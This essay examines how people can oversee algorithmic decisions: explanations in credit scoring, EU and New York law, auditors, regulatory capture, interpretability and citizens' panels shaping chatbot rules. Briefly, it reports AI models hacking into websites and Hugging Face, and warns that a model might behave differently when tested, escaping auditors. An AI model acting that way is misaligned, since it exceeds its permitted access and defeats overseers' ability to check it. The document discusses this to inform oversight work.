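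Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant earns £24,000 and, according to her file, owes £8,000. Her score is 48 − 24 = 24, so the bank refuses her. Several changes would have been enough:

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £24,000 | £8,000 | 24 |
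| Earn £3,000 more | £27,000 | £8,000 | 30 |
| Owe £2,000 less | £24,000 | £6,000 | 30 |
| Earn £1,500 more and owe £1,000 less | £25,500 | £7,000 | 30 |

Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. To compare changes in income with changes in debt, they measure each change against how much people typically differ on that input. If customers' incomes typically differ from the median by £9,000 and their debts by £2,000, a £3,000 rise in income counts as a third of a typical difference, while paying off £2,000 of debt counts as a full one. The bank would therefore tell this applicant that she needed to earn more, although she might find it much easier to pay off the debt.

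If she learned from an explanation that the bank thought she owed £8,000, she could reply that £2,000 of it belonged to someone else. Her score would have been 30 without that mistake, so she would have a good case for a new decision.

But suppose the bank tells her only that she would have got the loan if she had earned £27,000. A bank that ignored debt and lent to everyone who earned at least £27,000 would give her the same explanation, although paying off her debts would make no difference there. She can't tell from this which rule her bank uses.

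She also doesn't learn how well the score predicts repayment, or whether the bank has a good reason to count a pound of debt one and a half times as heavily as a pound of income. Explaining an unfair rule accurately doesn't make it fair. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that justifying decisions matters more than explaining models.

A counterfactual isn't advice either. If she borrows £4,000 for a course that raises her salary to £27,000, she has the income the bank mentioned, but her debts are now £12,000 and her score has fallen to 18. The bank may also have changed its formula by the time she applies again.

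### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations can make people trust AI without making them better at judging it. Most of this evidence is about people who use AI to make decisions, such as loan officers, rather than the people those decisions affect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone.

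A loan reviewer can check "her income is below £27,000" against a payslip in seconds, but can't easily check a statement that the applicant resembles people who failed to repay, though it may sound just as convincing. The citations in the default-judgment study probably helped because they showed people where to look.

The content of an explanation matters too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness on people making parole decisions with AI, and found that their decisions became fairer. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is imperfect. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who agrees with it in 90% of cases may have caught every mistake or missed most of them.

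It is hard to stay alert when a system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them useful help is not straightforward. A more accurate AI may even make the task harder, because a reviewer who finds one mistake in 200 cases has less reason to check the next case carefully than a reviewer who finds one in ten.

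### Is there a right to an explanation?

People may be entitled to explanations even if these don't improve decisions. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to put her case to those who make decisions about her and to plan her behaviour around their rules.

Vredenburgh argues that this ability matters especially in institutions that have power over people and that people can't avoid, such as a welfare agency. Secret or unintelligible rules seriously threaten it. A claimant who doesn't know what counts as a change of circumstances can't report one in time, and if her payments stop, she can't say which fact the agency got wrong. People need explanations to protect this ability, and Vredenburgh thinks the burden of providing them is tolerable.

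The right she defends covers both how a rule led to a decision and what justifies the rule. Applicants need to know how the decision was reached to correct their files, and a counterfactual explanation tells them part of this. It doesn't include the rule's justification, which voters and campaigners need to argue that the bank shouldn't use the rule at all.

*No right to an explanation* rejects this conclusion. It distinguishes several things such a right might cover, including an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and a more general account of the system, and argues that in most cases people have no right to them.

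A right to an explanation may make decisions less accurate. Suppose a simple rule that anyone can check wrongly refuses 60 out of 1,000 borrowers, and a complicated model wrongly refuses 40. If the law requires the simple rule, 20 more people lose loans they would have repaid. They might reasonably prefer the loan to the explanation. The conflict between accuracy and explanation is probably sharpest where nobody can write down the right criteria in advance, as when an employer tries to predict who will be good at a new job, a judgement that human interviewers can't always explain either.

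This objection is a weaker argument against letting people see and correct their data. The bank can keep its complicated model and still show the applicant which debts it counted.

### What European law gives people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some control over decisions made solely by software. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects are legal or similarly significant. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

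The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has narrowed it. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

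The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what people can find out about automated assessments of them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

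The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

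An expert appointed by an Austrian court had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores the bureau had produced with the same rule over a year. Few people would read such a list, but someone who did could check whether the bureau's explanation was true. A simple counterfactual is easier to understand than all this information, but harder to verify.

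The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that banks use to assess credit and employers use to recruit. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed this requirement for such systems to 2 December 2027.

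Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules cover a high-risk system already in use before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without complying. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, but it may have bought the model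 from another company. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that suppliers have a separate duty to make high-risk systems clear enough for their customers to interpret.

The Omnibus didn't change Article 86, but people probably can't make much use of it until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start. Article 86 also gives people no right to a new decision.

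| Law | Which decisions | What an applicant gets | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those made solely by software | In many cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Those made solely by software | Her data and an explanation of how the software used it | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Those involving high-risk AI | Nothing directly, but someone must be able to oversee the system | Postponed |
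| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on high-risk AI, even if a person decides | An explanation | Probably little practical use yet |

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the rewrite. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider changes, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until member states and Parliament agree.

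Canada's rules for federal agencies, as Green described them in 2021, instead require a person to be involved during any automated process likely to have a high impact, and to make the final decision. People don't have to complain first, so the rules also protect those who don't know that an agency used software. But the rules don't apply to private banks, and Green's evidence suggests that having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee a better one.

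### Who appeals?

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but only for people who appeal, and some of those affected never find out that software was involved. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many Europeans contest automated decisions under Article 22, or how many succeed.

The share of appeals that succeed can be misleading because it leaves out people who never appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. The bank can report that 80% of appeals succeed, but it has corrected only 8% of its mistakes. A high success rate may mean that the appeals process is fair, that many of the original decisions were wrong, or both.

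An appeals system can leave many wrong decisions uncorrected. After making false fraud findings, Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed about 70% of the penalties that nobody had appealed, so most of the people who didn't appeal had a good case.

The Dun & Bradstreet case suggests why few people would fight for an explanation. The dispute was about a phone contract worth €120 a year. The woman won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision decided that the bureau had already told her enough. She went back to court, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after her first victory.

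Her persistence did help other people. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. But individual wins against Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed.

A successful appeal could help more people if the company then had to look for similar mistakes. If a stranger's loan ended up on the woman's file because the credit bureau matched people by name alone, the bureau could check the files of everyone who shares a name with another borrower. Many of them would not know that their files were wrong.

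## Can regulators and auditors control AI for the public?

A regulator could order a credit bureau to look for every file with the same mistake, including the files of people who have never complained. Delegated control can therefore protect people who don't know they need protection, which an appeal can't do. It works as a chain. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes a law and pays a regulator to enforce it, and the regulator makes companies obey. The chain can break in several places:

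| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Public and legislature | Companies lobby harder than voters do |
| Legislature and regulator | The law gives the regulator too little power or money |
| Regulator and company | The company knows more than the regulator, or the regulator comes to serve it |
| Regulator and public | The public can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job |

### How drug approval works

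Medicines are a good model because hardly anyone who takes them could judge them. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and works, usually by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. The company doesn't have to know how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still disagree about how it steadies mood. For medicines, the burden of proof is on the seller, whereas under Robodebt it was on the people the system accused.

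In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, and was still asking when doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where most parents had never heard of Kelsey.

Approval is worse at catching rare or slow harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

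A pill still contains the same molecule ten years after its trial, but AI companies such as Waymo keep changing their software. For AI in medical devices, the FDA lets a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it plans and how it will test them. Changes that stay within the plan need no new application. This suits software that only reads X-rays, but a plan for a chatbot would be much harder to write because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

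### Testing results without understanding the software

An auditor can do as the FDA does and test what a system decides without knowing how it decides. Suppose a bank's software gets 1% of applications wrong, and an auditor checks 300 random decisions against the applicants' documents. Each decision has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

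Now suppose the software makes mistakes only with a group that makes up 2% of applicants, such as recent immigrants, and gets 10% of their applications wrong. A random decision then has a 0.2% chance of being wrong (2% × 10%), and the chance of finding an error falls to:

1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

These applicants face ten times the error rate that everyone faced in the first example, but the auditor will probably find nothing because the sample would include only about six of them. Even if one of the six cases was a mistake, the auditor would see one error in 300 and have little reason to connect it with immigrants.

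| Errors | Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of everyone's | 300 at random | 95% |
| 10% within the small group | 300 at random | 45% |
| 10% within the small group | 1,500 at random | 95% |
| 10% within the small group | 30 from that group | 96% |

Random checks are most likely to miss harm to small minorities. Thirty checks on people in the harmed group work as well as 1,500 on people chosen at random, but the auditor first has to suspect that the group is being harmed. A charity that keeps hearing from immigrants with the same problem could tell the auditor where to look, even if nobody there knows anything about credit models.

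The auditor also has to know what the right decision was. Documents can show that a debt belongs to someone else, but they can't show that an applicant the bank refused would have repaid the loan.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers who use certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

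The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, unless another law prohibits it.

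For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software, but only one would need an audit if the other said it gave the software's score less weight.

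The published audits are often weak. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 of them and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the sex of another 50 applicants in the example above is unknown. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the ratio for women would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Making the same extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

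Some audits may reveal nothing about the software. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator. An employer can also rely on an audit based mostly or entirely on data from other companies' applicants.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the city's law, also lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though random checks already tend to miss such small groups. Ratios for small groups are unreliable because, with five applicants, a single decision changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and success rate, according to the National Law Review. But Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently gave no ratio for Native Americans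 or Pacific Islanders. Combining several years of data would have been another way to deal with small numbers.

Enforcement was poor too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an investigation of the department by the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department.

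The city has a similar problem with its own AI. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). An agency can leave a tool off the list because it doesn't recognise the tool as AI or doesn't want to disclose it.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator may know enough to act and still not act in the public's interest. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal and that industries generally get the regulation they want.

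Part of the reason is that each company has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule would save ten million borrowers £2 a year each and cost five lenders £3 million each. Borrowers would gain £20 million in total and lenders would lose £15 million. But few borrowers would write to a politician over £2, and those who don't know that the software exists wouldn't write at all. Each lender could spend £1 million fighting the rule and still save £2 million if it were defeated.

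Industry lobbying seems to have influenced which software New York's hiring law covers, according to research cited by Gerchick and colleagues. The lobbying also seems to have influenced the law's focus on race and sex, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy.

Drug regulators are also exposed to industry influence. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on human medicines. The official who oversaw its approval of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller, took a job with the drug's maker a few years later. Officials who hope to work for an industry have a reason not to annoy it, though his move doesn't prove he did the company any favours.

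Regulatory capture is hard to distinguish from necessary advice in AI, because the companies employ many of the people who understand the technology best. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses criticism that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing safety measures and policies the company had supported, including some that put it at a considerable disadvantage. Both sides may be right, since a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft rules that it can easily accept.

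### American oversight in late 2026

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. They promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

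In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

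A company that hires its own auditor can usually switch to a more lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accord includes no equivalent board or restrictions for AI auditors.

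The promised controls also focus on dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Even excellent audits of those dangers would not show a job applicant whether the software that rejected her was fair.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can legally compel companies to provide information. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI after several incidents in which their models hacked into websites, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Two weeks later it ordered nine companies, including airlines and delivery firms, to explain how they use personal data to set prices, which a shopper could not find out on her own. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Let's Try This Again* (2026), a similar inquiry in 2024 questioned the firms that supply pricing services, while this one questions the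 brands themselves and also covers how some of them pay their workers.

The FTC's power to act on the answers is more limited. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) explains that the agency acknowledges Congress has not given it the authority to ban personalised pricing altogether, so it can act only against deceptive or unfair uses. This limit comes from Congress, so more expertise at the FTC wouldn't remove it. New York's city council did vote in November for a ban, which would take effect a year after becoming law.

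The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Ferguson can pursue both leadership and regulation, but the two aims will sometimes conflict.

### European enforcement

The European Union has stronger powers over companies that build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory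 Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission still knows much less than the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao (2026) reports in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on companies' accounts of what their models do.

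National authorities are responsible for overseeing most job screens and credit models. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be. The AI Act's main rules for these systems don't start until December 2027, although data protection law already applies. For now, the new powers are strongest over chatbots and weakest over credit scores, which people can't avoid the way they can avoid a chatbot.

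Some rules are easier to enforce because investigators only have to see what an AI system produces, without looking inside the software. One example is the EU's ban of 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Members of the public can complain, and fines can reach 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

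### When builders don't fully understand their models

More staff and documents can close only part of the knowledge gap, because the companies don't fully understand their models either. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Developers choose the training method and the data, but training sets the model's internal numbers, and there may be trillions of them.

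Researchers can see all the numbers inside an AI model but have trouble saying what they mean. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, then looked for combinations of neurons. By 2025, teams mapping the same model were getting different results. A pattern that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to text that had nothing to do with religion.

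For practical tasks such as detecting when a model is lying, these maps generally did no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers then gave up hope of finding one technique that would explain everything, and now use many. In work from December 2025, for example, Anthropic trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own internal activity. An auditor could learn something from such answers, but would still need a way to verify them.

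Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary checks on one model that about 90% of the signals from its neurons each have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this important work but doesn't think it means researchers will soon understand whole models. Knowing what most parts of a model do is also not enough to predict when it will fail.

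Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares AI to steam engines, which people used long before they understood the physics. The comparison is useful for regulation too. In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test steamboat boilers with pressurised water, and inspectors could find leaks this way without understanding the physics of heat.

Unlike a boiler, software can detect when it is being inspected. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring the exhaust while driving. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and auditors can't rule that out if they can't interpret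 the model's internal workings. They therefore need records of what a system did in ordinary use, as well as the results of tests it could detect.

This matters more for a chatbot that can take actions than for a credit-scoring model. A bank can hand over records of thousands of real decisions, and its model can only produce a number.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Whether a person or institution is trustworthy depends on their competence, honesty and reliability, but people can trust a fraud or distrust an excellent regulator. O'Neill therefore thinks the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and nobody else, rather than simply to trust more.

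By this standard, Americans' low confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI isn't necessarily a problem, though it would be if the regulators were good. A campaign in 2024 to reassure people about New York's hiring law would have made matters worse, because the law's enforcement didn't deserve their trust.

The case for relying on expert bodies is much the same as Hardwig's case for relying on engineers. Expert bodies can work on a problem full-time and demand documents that no citizen could get. Regulators could never act on a credit model if every voter had to understand it first.

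Critics can reply that regulators tend to answer to whoever can judge their work, and if the public can't, they will tend to answer to the industry. The public also sees only some of a regulator's mistakes. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims are known and have lawyers. If it delays a good one, most of the people who die waiting never learn that it could have saved them, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. With credit scores, regulators are probably too lenient instead, because wrongly refused borrowers are hard to find and neglecting them may have no political consequences.

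O'Neill was also wary of audits, because professionals can end up serving auditors' targets instead of the public. New York's employers could meet their legal duty with an audit that used invented applicants. O'Neill wanted evidence that people can assess, which publishing more documents doesn't necessarily provide.

The comptroller's investigation let the public judge the regulator, because a separate body with access to the department's files and a different boss had checked its work and published the result in plain numbers. Anyone can understand that the department found one problem where the comptroller's office found at least 17, without knowing what an impact ratio is. New York's voters elect the comptroller, so the department couldn't replace a critic it disliked. But by then the law had been in force for nearly two and a half years, and few regulators of AI have anyone checking them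 so closely.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. By September 2026 it had announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The city also had a new mayor, who had promised tougher enforcement, so the comptroller's recommendations may not be the only reason for the new division. That month the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. Under the settlement, workers can send records of their trips directly to the new division, so its analysts will no longer have to rely on the company's account of what it paid.

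## Can ordinary citizens decide together how AI should behave?

A regulator can protect people who have never heard of it, but it also makes decisions for them. Kasy and others want people to take part in these decisions themselves, for example by serving on randomly chosen panels. Sceptics doubt that people with jobs and children could learn enough to be useful. Two American writers had much the same disagreement about democracy in general in the 1920s.

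### Lippmann and Dewey

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that voters cannot do what democratic theory requires of them. He had read a citizenship textbook that described twelve problems of city government in eleven pages but never explained how anyone could follow them all while earning a living and raising children. Lippmann's job was to follow public affairs, and he admitted that he couldn't keep up either. He didn't think schools could solve this, because new problems appear faster than teachers can teach them.

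Lippmann concluded that the public should leave the substance of a problem to the people directly involved, with officials stepping in if they can't agree. In his view, everyone else can only back one side, and should do so in a crisis, judging by simple signs such as which side is willing to follow a clear rule. For example, an Australian voter who knew nothing about income averaging could still have backed whoever demanded that the welfare agency prove people owed the debts it claimed.

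Lippmann accepted that the public doesn't challenge power until it causes a crisis, but credit scoring can harm thousands of people one at a time without causing one.

In his 1927 reply, the philosopher John Dewey agreed that the public was confused and that experts should do the research, but he didn't want experts to decide policy. He argued that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is better at mending it, and that experts who never hear from the wearers lose touch with what people need. Citizens have to judge what the research means for their common concerns, and Dewey thought discussion before a vote helps them do this. He also thought nobody could know how capable the public was while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts from it.

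Parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could easily have told officials that a mistake on a form isn't fraud, even though they probably couldn't have built a better fraud model.

Dewey put his hopes in local, face-to-face communities but didn't explain how to rebuild them. Citizens' panels are one way to create something similar for a few days.

### Panels and assemblies on AI

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit on AI safety. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought together about a dozen people from across England to follow it. For a week they heard talks at a public event alongside the summit, questioned experts and compared their experiences. They made seven recommendations, according to Connected by Data (2024). Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) that the first was for a global governing body for AI that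 would include citizens.

In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), published two weeks later, Connected by Data mentioned one reference to the panel, in a write-up of an event on AI and the climate, and asked readers to report any others. That is too soon to judge the panel's influence, but nobody at the summit had a duty to respond to the panel.

A smaller project looked at particular AI systems instead of global policy. Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine people at events in Salford and Stockport and gave them two days' training on data, AI and ethics. They learned to examine AI research and products, consider the possible harms and make recommendations.

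Taiwan's government organised its own assembly. Scammers had been using AI-generated videos of celebrities in online adverts, so the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected about 450 volunteers who roughly matched the population. In March 2024 they met online in small groups to discuss how to keep information trustworthy. In July Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for adverts. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, gives the assembly some of the credit for the law. But fraud was already a political priority, so the government might have acted anyway.

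In a more recent panel, around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 European Union member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations on democracy, including on AI and social media. The European Commission said these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but that doesn't commit it to adopting any of them.

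Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has also used public discussions to prepare new rules on AI in healthcare. In June 2026 it published the results, along with evidence from patients, doctors and companies (MHRA, 2026). Contributors strongly supported checking AI tools after hospitals start using them as well as before. The findings went to a commission that advises the regulator, so they could affect the rules, but the regulator still decides.

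### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", which was then a list of written principles. Anthropic's staff had chosen them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write a different list:

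1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials that included them had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis, a website that Taiwan had used in 2015 to consult people about Uber. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples.
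3. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged statements that said much the same thing.
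6. They reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
7. During training, the model wrote pairs of answers, an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the model learned to prefer answers like the winners.

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get in. The scoring stops a larger group from simply outvoting a smaller one, as these invented examples show. They assume that group A is twice the size of group B:

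| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | No, just |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups are blind, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and easily gets in.

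The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to use, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what the AI should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The two did equally well on language and maths, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

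The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, from the very liberal to the very conservative. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the researchers think the model did worse because it more often declined to give an opinion.

These tests don't show whether the model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The public's list also includes no guidance for when principles conflict. For example, most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but they may disagree about what it should say to someone who has written a bad poem.

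In March 2024, Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this project to the constitution for its new Claude models. So the public changed a chatbot that millions of people use, but Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to adopt.

### Can AI help people agree?

The Americans voted on each other's statements but never discussed them. Discussion takes time, and a good mediator can handle only so many people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do the mediator's job. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through rational discussion.

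Groups of about five people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. Participants ranked the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions for another vote.

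Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the study doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator.

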